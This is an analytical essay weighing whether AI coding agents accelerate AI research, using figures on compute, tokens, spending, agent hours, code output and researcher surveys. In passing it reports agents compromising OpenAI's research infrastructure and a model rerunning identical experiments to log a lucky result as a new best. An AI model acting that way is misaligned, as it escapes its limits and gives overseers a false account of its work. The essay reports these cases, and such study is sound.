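The best reason to take the 100-fold figure seriously is that other teams want the same chips. In July OpenAI wrote of "a compute-constrained world" in which demand for models was growing faster than capacity. There was enough demand to use every available chip, old or new. Second Thoughts reported that rental prices for the H100, by then four years old, had begun to rise sharply after a long decline.

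When OpenAI gives more chips to coding agents, it gives up using them to serve paying customers or test new training methods. The people who make this choice can see how the agents perform on real research, which outsiders cannot. The rise in internal compute is therefore much better evidence than a survey in which employees say they like the tool. Cunningham and colleagues list it among the best evidence for acceleration and think it suggests that AI has become dramatically more valuable in research.

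The share also affects how strong the loop is, because it helps determine how much research effort responds to capability. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this response can be estimated by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to inference for agents by a measure of how much a better model is worth compared with running more copies of the existing one. If that measure stayed the same and spending followed compute, a 100-fold rise in the share would have made the response 100 times stronger.

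This is a serious argument, but it still depends on agents' share of research spending, which is missing. A response 100 times stronger than a negligible one may still be weak. If agents account for 1 percent of research spending, even a large improvement in the models would add little to research effort by this route, while at 20 percent it could add a lot.

OpenAI's choice also shows only what the company expects to gain, and it could be wrong. Laboratories had been using coding agents at this scale for only a few months, and finding out whether the extra code and experiments led to better models can take longer. Even if the company is right, the agents may be just a very good tool, which is not enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

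In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to reallocate scarce compute quickly, and it later published some of the data. On 20 July, after finding that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training. It then restored the service with significant new restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, fell sharply while teams changed how they worked. OpenAI also paused this training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

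The second round of restrictions was narrower. On 7 August OpenAI confined work on Astra, a model it had not yet released, to more secure environments because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the allocation of chips to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models went from about a quarter of the compute in question to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2 percent.

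So OpenAI had other uses for most of this compute ready within a week. This supports the deduction in the table above, because a chip assigned to coding agents would otherwise have done something else. It also supports the view that OpenAI gives up something of value when it assigns chips to agents, but it does not show how much the company gains by doing so. Researchers could switch quickly because they had other experiments that seemed worth running, and some of those may have been nearly as useful as the work on Astra. OpenAI's data cover only how chips were allocated, so they do not show whether the replacement experiments taught researchers as much.

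The August data also cover one week and a particular set of reinforcement learning workloads, none of which involve coding inference. In July, when the restrictions affected the training service itself, compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply instead of moving smoothly to other models. Compute can move easily between projects only if the systems needed to run them are working.

OpenAI concluded that a company will naturally put compute subject to new controls to other uses, and that discussions about slowing AI down should take this into account. For the same reason, any future change in the share of compute used for coding agents needs careful interpretation. If the share fell, the agents might have become less useful, or they might be as useful as ever and the company might have moved the chips to something it wanted more.

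## How to read a rise in tokens, spending and agent hours

A company can give its coding agents more chips without getting more work from them. Tokens, spending and running time track that work more closely than the number of chips does, because they measure how much the agents read, wrote and ran. OpenAI has published several such figures since June 2026, but they are easy to confuse because they cover different people and periods and use different units.

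The 22-fold rise in agent tokens that OpenAI reported in July covers the whole company. When its researchers began testing GPT‑5.6, their average daily output tokens rose to more than twice the highest level seen with GPT‑5.5. (Output tokens are the ones a model writes, as opposed to the ones it reads.)

OpenAI's September post used dollars and hours instead. By mid-August the median researcher's agents used more than $600 worth of tokens a day at API prices, which are what outside developers pay. At the 90th percentile, which only one researcher in ten exceeds, the figure was over $7,000. The research organisation's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday its people put in. In November OpenAI updated the spending figures for October to $2,400 at the median and $23,000 at the 90th percentile.

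| Period | Who | What OpenAI measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to June 2026 | Median active worker in each department | Output tokens over 28 days, from agents and chat | Up 13-fold (legal) to 56-fold (research) |
| Six months to July 2026 | Whole company | Agent tokens | Up about 22-fold |
| Testing of GPT‑5.6 | Average active researcher | Output tokens per day | Over twice the GPT‑5.5 peak |
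| Mid-August 2026 | Median researcher; 90th percentile | Tokens per day at API prices | Over $600; over $7,000 |
| Mid-August 2026 | Whole research organisation | Agent workdays per human workday | 3.1 |
| October 2026 | Median researcher; 90th percentile | Tokens per day at API prices | $2,400; $23,000 |
| October 2026 | Each researcher | Agent workdays per calendar day | 5.7 |

OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Other companies publish little that can be compared with OpenAI's figures. Anthropic publishes the share of its AI R&D work that Claude leads, which was 26 percent in August, but this measures who does the work rather than how many tokens it takes. Google appears to have published nothing similar about its researchers.

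Median daily spending has climbed steeply. Tunguz, an investor who writes a technology blog, puts it at $14 in late March. Finance.ua's *OpenAI раскрыла, сколько ее исследователи тратят на ИИ-агентов для программирования* gives $162 for July, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives $1,500 for September. From July to October it rose about 15-fold. Willison guesses that the jump in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT‑6 Astra. If he is right, a better model led to much heavier use within weeks. For a feedback loop, heavier use would also have to lead to a better model, and spending figures can't show whether it does.

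### Why token counts grow

A token count is the product of four numbers:

tokens = users × sessions per user × steps per session × tokens per step

A session is one task that someone gives an agent. In each step of a session, the model reads what has happened so far and then writes something or uses a tool. Total token use is the number of users times the sessions per user, the steps per session and the tokens per step, so it can rise 22-fold without a dramatic change in any of the four. Twice the users, 2.2 times the sessions per user, 2.5 times the steps per session and twice the tokens per step would be enough. Each of the four can rise without the company doing any more research.

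The number of users rises whenever another department adopts agents, and the 22-fold figure includes sales, marketing and finance. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In January, Codex produced almost none of the output tokens of teams such as legal and recruiting. Its share reached about 20 percent by early April and about 75 percent within another month. During this period OpenAI ran training sessions to get its staff to use Codex, and it did not limit their usage.

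Sessions per user rise when people hand over more work, but also when agents fail and people try again. A researcher might run the same task five times and keep the best result, which may be sensible but uses five times the tokens for one piece of work.

Steps per session rise when agents check their work more often or start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of the task. An agent monitoring a training run overnight adds steps every time it checks the run, even if nothing has gone wrong.

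Tokens per step rise when a model reasons for longer or has more to reread. Suppose an agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, of which the agent writes 500. If it rereads the whole record at every step, it will have read 10.1 million tokens after 100 steps and written only 50,000. After 200 steps it will have read about 40 million, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading. Agents can avoid some of this by summarising the record as they go. Even so, a company's token figure depends heavily on whether it counts all tokens or only output tokens, and OpenAI did not specify which the 22-fold figure covers.

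Token counts can also understate growth in useful work. OpenAI found that GPT‑5.6 did a set of financial research tasks equally well with 21 percent fewer input tokens when it wrote small programs to sort the data. A laboratory whose agents learned many such techniques could do more research without using more tokens.

### What the dollar figures measure

OpenAI gets the figure of $600 a day for its median researcher's agents by multiplying their tokens by its list prices, which, as The Rundown AI points out, do not show what the work costs the company. List prices normally include a profit margin, and costs can fall while prices stay the same. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT‑5.6 Sol, its flagship model at the time, helped to cut the cost of serving its models by 20 percent. At that saving,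 the same money buys 25 percent more inference. A spending series at list prices would not show this small example of AI making AI cheaper to run.

However, list prices are useful for estimating the revenue OpenAI gives up when its employees use tokens. While chips are scarce, that revenue is roughly the list price of those tokens. List prices would overstate the loss if agents did much of their work at night, when customers might need fewer chips.

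Spending also depends on which model people choose. GPT‑5.6 Sol costs $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, while Luna, the smallest model in the family, costs $1 and $6. Someone who moves from Luna to Sol pays five times as much for the same number of tokens. Switching models can also lower spending. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that Terra, the middle model, matches GPT‑5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price. If staff were already using Astra in August, OpenAI had to assign a price to a model it was not yet selling.

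Spending is not a reliable measure of the number of tasks either. Compared with its usual price, OpenAI charges 90 percent less for text that a model rereads from a stored copy and 25 percent more to store new text. At Sol's prices, the 100-step task above costs about $7.70, and nearly two-thirds of that pays for rereading. The 200-step task costs about $25. So $600 could pay for 78 of the shorter tasks or 24 of the longer ones.

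### What a median leaves out

The median describes the person in the middle, so it can rise much faster than total use. Imagine 100 researchers, of whom 45 each use $500 worth of tokens a day and the rest use none, so the median is zero. If ten more start using $500 a day, the median becomes $500, although the total rises by only 22 percent. OpenAI's median was close to zero in February, so part of its later growth could have come from heavy users becoming a majority in this way.

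A median can also hide most of the spending. In mid-August, the top tenth of researchers each spent at least $7,000 a day, which adds $700 to the average per researcher. The next four-tenths each spent at least $600, which adds another $240. The average was therefore at least $940, more than 50% above the median of $600. The same calculation for October gives an average of at least $3,260.

OpenAI has not published the agents' share of research spending, but these averages allow a rough estimate. If the research organisation had 1,000 people and they used agents at the mid-August average rate every day of the year, their use would come to at least $340 million at list prices. That is about 4 percent of the $9 billion that Epoch AI expected OpenAI to spend on research compute in 2025. At the October average, the share would be about 13 percent. Both percentages could be too high or too low,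 since the staff number is a guess, list prices exceed costs, the averages are minimums, and the 2026 budget is presumably larger. Still, it looks plausible that the share was no longer negligible by the autumn, at a few percent or more.

### One agent that never goes home

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday is equivalent to about three-quarters of a non-stop agent for each person in the research organisation, assuming people work five days a week. An agent that never stops completes three eight-hour workdays a day, or 21 a week. Divided by a person's five workdays, that is 4.2 agent-workdays per human workday.

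Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives the October figure as 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, a different unit from the earlier figure. For people who work five days a week, this equals about 8 agent-workdays per human workday. Running time therefore grew about 2.6-fold in roughly two months, whereas the unconverted figures would show less than a doubling. Infobae adds that the October figure was 11 times the May level, which implies about 0.7 agent-workdays per human workday in May. This fits OpenAI's statement that its researchers worked more hours than their agents until June.

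Tunguz writes that a 40-fold rise in spending bought three times the working hours. This compares growth in spending over time with the ratio of agents' hours to people's hours on a single date. By the same conversion, agents' hours grew more than fourfold between May and mid-August. He is more convincing when he says that the ratio describes one engineer supervising three shifts of machine time and does not mean three times the productivity.

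An hour of running time can also include a lot of waiting. Johnston and colleagues count gaps of up to 30 minutes between a model's responses as active time, so if an agent starts a test and waits 25 minutes for the result, all 25 minutes count. This is reasonable, since running tests is part of the work, and they removed longer gaps because these often mean that an agent is waiting for its user. If OpenAI's later figures follow the same rule, agents spend part of their workdays waiting for other programs to finish.

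The heaviest users also account for many of these hours. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June, while someone at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents running nonstop. By mid-October, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16. OpenAI's September counts of simultaneous agents include subagents, so a researcher who gives one task to GPT‑5.6 in its four-agent ultra setting could count as running four agents.

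An agent hour doesn't correspond to a fixed number of human hours. An agent might finish in one hour what takes a person a day, or spend a night on a mistaken approach. If the next model did the same tasks in half the time, agent hours would fall even though the agents had become more useful.

### Dividing compute by tokens

Dividing OpenAI's two July figures, a 100-fold rise in compute share and a 22-fold rise in tokens, is valid only if both describe the same work. If they did, compute per token would have risen about 4.5-fold, or about eightfold after allowing for the estimated 1.8-fold growth in total research compute. Larger models and longer contexts make a large rise possible.

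But the fraction 100/22 doesn't measure the rise in compute per token, because the two figures probably describe different work. The compute figure covers only coding, while the token figure also includes work outside research, where growth was slower. Suppose the tokens behind the compute figure grew 56-fold, as the median researcher's did over a slightly longer period. Compute per token would then have risen only 1.8-fold, or 3.2-fold after allowing for growth in total compute. And if the 22-fold figure counts only output tokens, more rereading would raise compute but not the token count.

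### Growth in departments that do no research

Legal and customer support teams are a useful comparison because they do not build AI models. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reported that between November 2025 and June 2026 median use rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal. Use rose at least 10-fold in every job function. The underlying study by Johnston and colleagues measured use as output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT combined, for workers active in the previous 28 days.

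Because the growth is multiplicative, doublings are the fairest way to compare departments. Research went through 5.8 doublings, customer support 5.0, engineering 4.8 and legal 3.7. If customer support is the right comparison, a department with no part in AI research had about 86 percent as many doublings as research. With legal as the comparison, the figure is about 64 percent.

Most of the rise therefore looks like a useful tool spreading through a company whose staff had unlimited access to it. The 32-fold growth in customer support cannot have come from its staff discovering better training methods. But every department got better models over these months, so the comparison does not separate enthusiasm for a new tool from real improvement in it.

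The departments also differed in how far they had already moved to agents. Engineers had moved most of their AI use to Codex by December, while lawyers and recruiters were still using ChatGPT. Switching from a chatbot to an agent causes a large one-off jump in tokens. Researchers had presumably made more of that switch before the period began, and their use still grew the most, which makes their lead more impressive than the raw multiples show. That lead may also have widened since June. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that the typical research employee's output had risen 124-fold since December, more than in any other function.

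Several ordinary things could explain research's lead. Researchers may get unreleased models earlier, and much of their work involves long experiments that an agent can set up and watch. They may also be getting more research done. We can't tell from the comparison which of these explain the lead.

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* found that customers' requests to the largest reasoning models grew 3.5-fold per active business user between 20 April and 22 November 2026, while all requests per user grew only 1.4-fold. Requests are not tokens, and a single request can now start hours of work, so actual use may have grown faster. Even so, both figures are far below the growth inside OpenAI. The report also compared 19 departments and found that use tended to grow faster where GPT‑5.6 had improved more on relevant tasks. The correlation was 0.34, so these improvements account for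 only about 12 percent of the variation between departments.

Johnston and colleagues argue that adoption depends on more than what a model can do, because people with the same model use it in different ways. In one week of June, 67 percent of users in outside organisations never ran more than one agent at a time, compared with 11 percent at OpenAI. They attribute such differences to access to files, management expectations, skills and ways of reviewing work.

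Incentives alone can raise token counts. Uber encouraged its staff to use as many tokens as possible, spent its annual AI budget in four months, and then had to cap spending, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. A chart of Uber's token use over those months might look much like OpenAI's, but it wouldn't be evidence that AI research is compounding.

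### What the researchers' agents work on

OpenAI has also sorted its researchers' agent tokens by kind of work, using Epoch AI's six phases of AI R&D. Every category grew between January and August, including code for research and infrastructure, which was already the largest in January. Technical help and monitoring of training runs also rose noticeably. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of output tokens.

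This pattern suggests that agents mostly carry out research that people have chosen, and OpenAI also says that people still set the priorities. But token shares are a poor measure of each phase's importance. An agent may need 100,000 tokens to write and debug an experiment, but might need only 50 to suggest a better one. Infobae reports that one researcher who worked on the initial training of GPT‑6.2 Astra credited Codex with key insights during their conversations. Those insights would add little to the token count, even if they saved months.

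An agent that monitors a training run by checking it every few minutes for a week uses a lot of tokens, and the useful result may be a single warning. If token use grows faster for monitoring than for planning, the reason could simply be that monitoring takes more tokens.

The use of tokens for technical help is easier to interpret because OpenAI also reported on how often researchers ask colleagues for help. As agents took on more of this work, researchers posted less often in a main internal channel where they ask other teams for help. Finance.ua says that daily requests have more than halved since January, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. The result is modest, but it is evidence that these tokens replaced some human work.

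### What a token figure needs beside it

Most token counts aren't accompanied by such data. As with compute, a company would need to state the starting level and the agents' share of research spending. It would also need to say which models and departments the count covers, and how much of it comes from rereading. Separate counts for existing and new users would show how much of a rise comes from heavier use and how much from adoption.

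Even a perfect count of tokens, spending or agent hours would measure only inputs to AI research. METR (2026) recommends also looking at trends in what the research produces, such as model capability, and estimating the contributions of human research and training compute to those trends. It notes that this evidence always comes late, since nobody can measure a capability until a model has it.

A quicker check is to ask researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation about keeping frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were that they would give up 40 percent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its compute. If salaries are a third of research spending and compute is the rest, growth accounting implies that losing 40 percent of staff would cut research effort by about 16 percent,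 and losing 30 percent of compute would cut it by about 21 percent. For the trade to be worth making, the agents must raise effort by roughly 19 to 27 percent.

That is a substantial gain, though far smaller than you might expect from the 11-fold rise in running time since May. It is also uncertain, because nobody had to give up colleagues or chips, and the calculation assumes that staff and compute can replace each other fairly easily even when a team loses much of either.

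The change in these answers from one model to the next would be more useful for judging the loop than their level. Suppose OpenAI repeated the survey after releasing a better model, and researchers offered 45 percent of their team's staff instead of 40. The implied gain from agents would rise from about 19 to 22 percent, so the new model would have added about 3 percent to research effort. Comparing that increase with a measure of how much the model had improved would give an estimate of how strongly research effort responds to capability, which is the least certain term in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

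## How to read a rise in researcher output

Researcher output should be more informative than tokens or agent hours, which are inputs to research, but the size of the rise depends heavily on which output one counts. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimate that AI tools, up to and including autonomous agents, led developers to write 17.3 times as much code but release only 1.3 times as much software.

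| Measure | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A commit is a set of related changes that a developer saves as one unit. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into the shared code, usually after a colleague has reviewed them. A release is a version of the software packaged for people to use.

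Developers choose whether to adopt AI tools, so adopters may differ from everyone else. Because many apparent non-users now use AI privately, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Poor matches could make every number in the table too high, but they would not easily explain why the numbers shrink so much from top to bottom.

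### Lines of code

Anthropic's best-known figures belong in the top row. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more, but they included scripts and experimental code that never reach the main codebase. The 80 percent figure is conservative because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's code, and the code not credited to Claude includes some that other software generated automatically.

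Anthropic reports in an essay that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere in the essay, it gives the same multiple relative to 2021–2025. The two figures can't both be exact, because output was already rising in 2025.

Claude's share of the code is weak evidence of how much work people do. If total code rose eightfold and Claude wrote 80 percent of it, the remaining 20 percent is 1.6 times as much code as engineers merged in 2024. People may still be typing less than before, since Claude's true share is above 80 percent and some of the rest isn't handwritten. But Claude's share would also be 80 percent if people wrote as much as before and Claude added four lines for each of theirs.

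Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. The company says it does not reward people for lines of code, which removes one motive for padding, but models can still write longer programs than a person would for the same job.

Code output has also risen sharply outside AI research. Anthropic notes that GitHub received about one billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a pace of roughly 14 billion a year. Most of the people behind that 14-fold rise are not building frontier models, so an eightfold rise inside Anthropic is weak evidence of anything specific to AI research.

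### Merged changes

Counting merged changes instead of lines removes some of the padding. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineering productivity within a year, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools and had many new projects, so the results are probably closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

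He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That ratio also reflects everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, and adjusted for changes over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain.

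Estimates of the average effect of adoption ranged from about 14 to 42 percent, depending on the method. The lowest estimates are based on the assumption that the company-wide rise in early 2026 would have happened anyway, so they may exclude part of AI's contribution.

Output rose about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and roughly doubled after nine months of use. This growth could have come from better models or from practice, and only better models would be feedback from AI capability. The researchers who measured this tried to separate the two explanations but could not. Each model release coincided with a steep rise in use, and when they tested a fake release date in August 2025, it showed as large an effect as the real ones.

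They also checked whether developers had gamed the target. Splitting work into smaller pieces would have made pull requests shorter, but the median length rose from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The number of new features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall, so the extra work was not mostly routine upkeep. None of these checks measures how useful the added code was.

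Much of the reviewing became automated. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share with automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Slower damage, such as code that nobody on the team understands, would take longer to show up. Anthropic has also introduced automated review of proposed changes, and it says human review has become a bottleneck there.

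Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. A frontier AI company's code is probably mostly recent, so the larger figure may be the better guide to AI's effect there.

This company's data also allow a rare comparison of tokens with output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. OpenAI's 22-fold rise in agent tokens could have come with a similarly modest increase in output, although its researchers do different work with different models.

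### Experiments

The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research than the amount of code. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026, and that the August figure was the highest for any month since it began counting in January 2025. Fortune (2026) described this as experiments per researcher, but OpenAI's figure covers only people who run experiments, so the average can rise when people who rarely run them stop altogether.

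OpenAI points out that its computing power has also grown significantly since 2025. If its research compute roughly tripled during 2025, as Epoch AI's estimates imply, each experimenter could have run many more experiments of the same size without help from AI. How many more depends on how fast the number of experimenters grew. Counting experiments per unit of compute would help correct for the growth in compute, though that count would also rise if people ran smaller experiments.

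Agents can inflate the count as well. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports a case in which a user asked the model to make some code run faster. After finishing the real optimisation, the model ran about 160 more experiments, all of which a tally of experiments would include. Most of them reran identical code to get a lucky measurement, and the model recorded one of the lucky results as a new best.

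The fall in requests for technical help is harder to inflate. Besides the drop in posts to its internal help channel, OpenAI reports a decline in attendance at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and says one team has stopped holding them. When an agent solves such a problem, it saves time for both the researcher who would have asked and the colleague who would have answered. OpenAI has not estimated the total time saved.

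### Fourfold output by their own account

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Mythos Preview, its newest model at the time. The median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would have with no AI. Answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of around 4. According to the system card, the question was about "the productivity uplift they experience from Claude Mythos Preview relative to zero AI assistance". The later essay adds that respondents were to consider "the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless".

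Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the claim would mean Anthropic was indifferent between its present situation and one in which all its technical staff did four hours of work in every hour but had no AI. The essay says this, if true, would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner, and asks whether Anthropic means it.

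The poll compared Mythos Preview with no AI at all, so the fourfold figure includes gains that earlier models had already produced. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay compared the poll with an earlier survey of 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimates ranged from 30 to 700 percent and averaged 152 percent, or 2.52 times the output. On that basis, Mythos Preview raised output by a further 59 percent. That would be a very large step between two models, but the calculation mixes an ordinary mean with a geometric mean, and an average of 16 estimates that vary so widely is unreliable.

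People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly chose which tasks 16 experienced developers could use AI for. The developers expected AI to speed them up, Fortune reported, but tasks took 19 percent longer with it, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. They thought AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

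In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant later described how such savings can vanish. The developer would look at social media while a prompt was running and stay there long after it had finished, though less often during the study. Fixing the same small faults in AI-written code also took time. We can learn little from the trial about today's tools, but it remains the best evidence that people can feel faster while working more slowly.

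METR (2026) tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools, starting in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI (interval: 38 percent less to 9 percent more). Newly recruited developers took 4 percent less (interval: 15 percent less to 9 percent more). These estimates correspond to speed gains of about 22 and 4 percent.

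METR considers the new results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also discouraged participation. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. METR is redesigning the study.

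METR (2026) also ran a survey with more careful questions, asking 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about speed and, separately, about value. For example, it asked how many people just like them, but without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. The median answer on speed was 3, while the medians on three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2.

These are still self-reports. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and the sample included METR's own contacts. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

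### One task and a whole job

METR separated speed from value because AI changes which tasks people do. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) describes an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes, while documents take as long as before. If the engineer still spends four hours on each activity, they finish four documents and eight pull requests a day.

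This engineer's uplift depends on which day's work is measured. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 1.5. If the engineer allocates time sensibly, the gain in value lies between the two. It is 1.41 if value depends equally on both kinds of work (METR uses the square root of documents times pull requests). The table also shows the case where a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

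| Question | AI makes pull requests twice as fast | AI makes pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster is one pull request? | 2 | 5 |
| How much longer would the new workload take without AI? | 1.5 | 3 |
| How much more valuable is the day's work? | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| How much faster is the old workload? | 1.33 | 1.67 |

All four answers are correct, although they range from 1.67 to 5 in the right-hand column. The gap between them widens as AI improves, because people do more of the work that has become easier.

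An extreme case shows how easily someone could arrive at a fourfold uplift. METR imagines an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI does nothing for the rest of the week, the week's work would have taken 3.9 times as long without it. But the academic would never have spent that long on a website, and may not need one much.

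METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a low-value task that someone does only because AI has reduced the effort it takes. Some work at Anthropic may be partly of this kind. In April 2026 Claude produced over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic presents them as work that would not otherwise have been done, so it had not considered them worth four years of an engineer's time. Epoch AI treats its own estimates of time saved as an upper bound for the same reason, since engineers without AI would build less or build differently.

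Anthropic's poll tried to avoid this problem by asking about projects that people would have worked on anyway. If respondents had considered only their old tasks, their estimates should have been lower than the gain in value. But a researcher can work on the same kind of project and still add extra plots, tests and dashboards. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of their new tasks, and Anthropic concedes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about such subtleties.

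Selection within a job has a similar effect. People give AI the tasks it does well, so the average speed-up on those tasks is higher than it would be on the rest. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that people regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11 percent of work in the economy, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time those tasks take by 80 percent. A fivefold speed-up on that share of work raises total output by only about 17 percent. METR thinks even this is probably too high, because people bring Claude the easiest cases within each kind of task.

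### Finished products

Results are the hardest thing to count. For software companies, the nearest measure is whether anyone uses what they release. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. Releases of new apps rose overall from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. Those apps may have been bad, or users may need longer to discover them.

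The economists put the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and later human work at 0.25, which means that neither can easily replace the other. If both mattered equally at the start, unlimited free code would raise the output of that stage by only about 26 percent, because people would still have to do the rest.

The comparison with an AI company is imperfect because the data leave out software that companies write for internal use, which is most of what an AI researcher produces. Internal software also doesn't have to attract users the way an app does, so a laboratory can use a better training tool the day someone finishes it.

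A laboratory's finished product is an improvement that makes it into the next model. Anthropic followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. In each case the contribution appeared to be real, but smaller than people had first thought or different in kind. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic admits to some selection bias, since it followed up positive claims and could have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

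### Discounting a claimed uplift

The first thing to check is which question people answered. If they compared speed, their answers need to be converted into value. Median value in METR's survey was 47 to 67 percent of median speed, and applying that ratio would reduce Anthropic's fourfold figure to between 1.9 and 2.7.

Another correction allows for people misjudging how much time they save. A fourfold uplift means that work takes 75 percent less time than before. If people overestimated the saving by 40 percentage points, as in METR's first trial, the real saving would be 35 percent and the uplift about 1.5. This is a large correction to base on 16 people using old tools. It also overlaps with the first correction, so applying both would discount the same error twice.

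Counts of code need a larger discount. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, releases rose only about 9 percent as much as lines of code, measured in doublings. At that ratio, Anthropic's eightfold rise in code, which is three doublings, would correspond to about a 1.2-fold rise in releases.

OpenAI's researchers would trade 40 percent of their team's staff for their agents, which provides another check on the rise in output. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. If agents multiplied it by four, giving up 75 percent of the staff would be justified.

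| Evidence | Correction | Uplift after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's poll: 4 times the output | Ratio of value to speed in METR's survey | 1.9 to 2.7 |
| Anthropic's poll: 4 times the output | Overestimate of time saved in METR's first trial | 1.5 |
| Anthropic's engineers: 8 times the code | Ratio of releases to lines of code in Demirer and colleagues | 1.2 |
| He and colleagues: 2.09 times the pull requests | Comparison with colleagues whose AI use did not change | 1.46 |
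| OpenAI's researchers: would give up 40 percent of staff | None | 1.7 |

Apart from the estimate by He and colleagues, these figures are rough conversions that none of the organisations has published. They also mix engineers with researchers, and much of the evidence dates from the spring of 2026, before several better models came out. An uplift of 1.5 to 2 looks like a reasonable guess for that period, and it may well be higher now. Anthropic estimated that even the fourfold uplift, if accurate, would less than double the overall pace of progress, because testing ideas also takes computing power.

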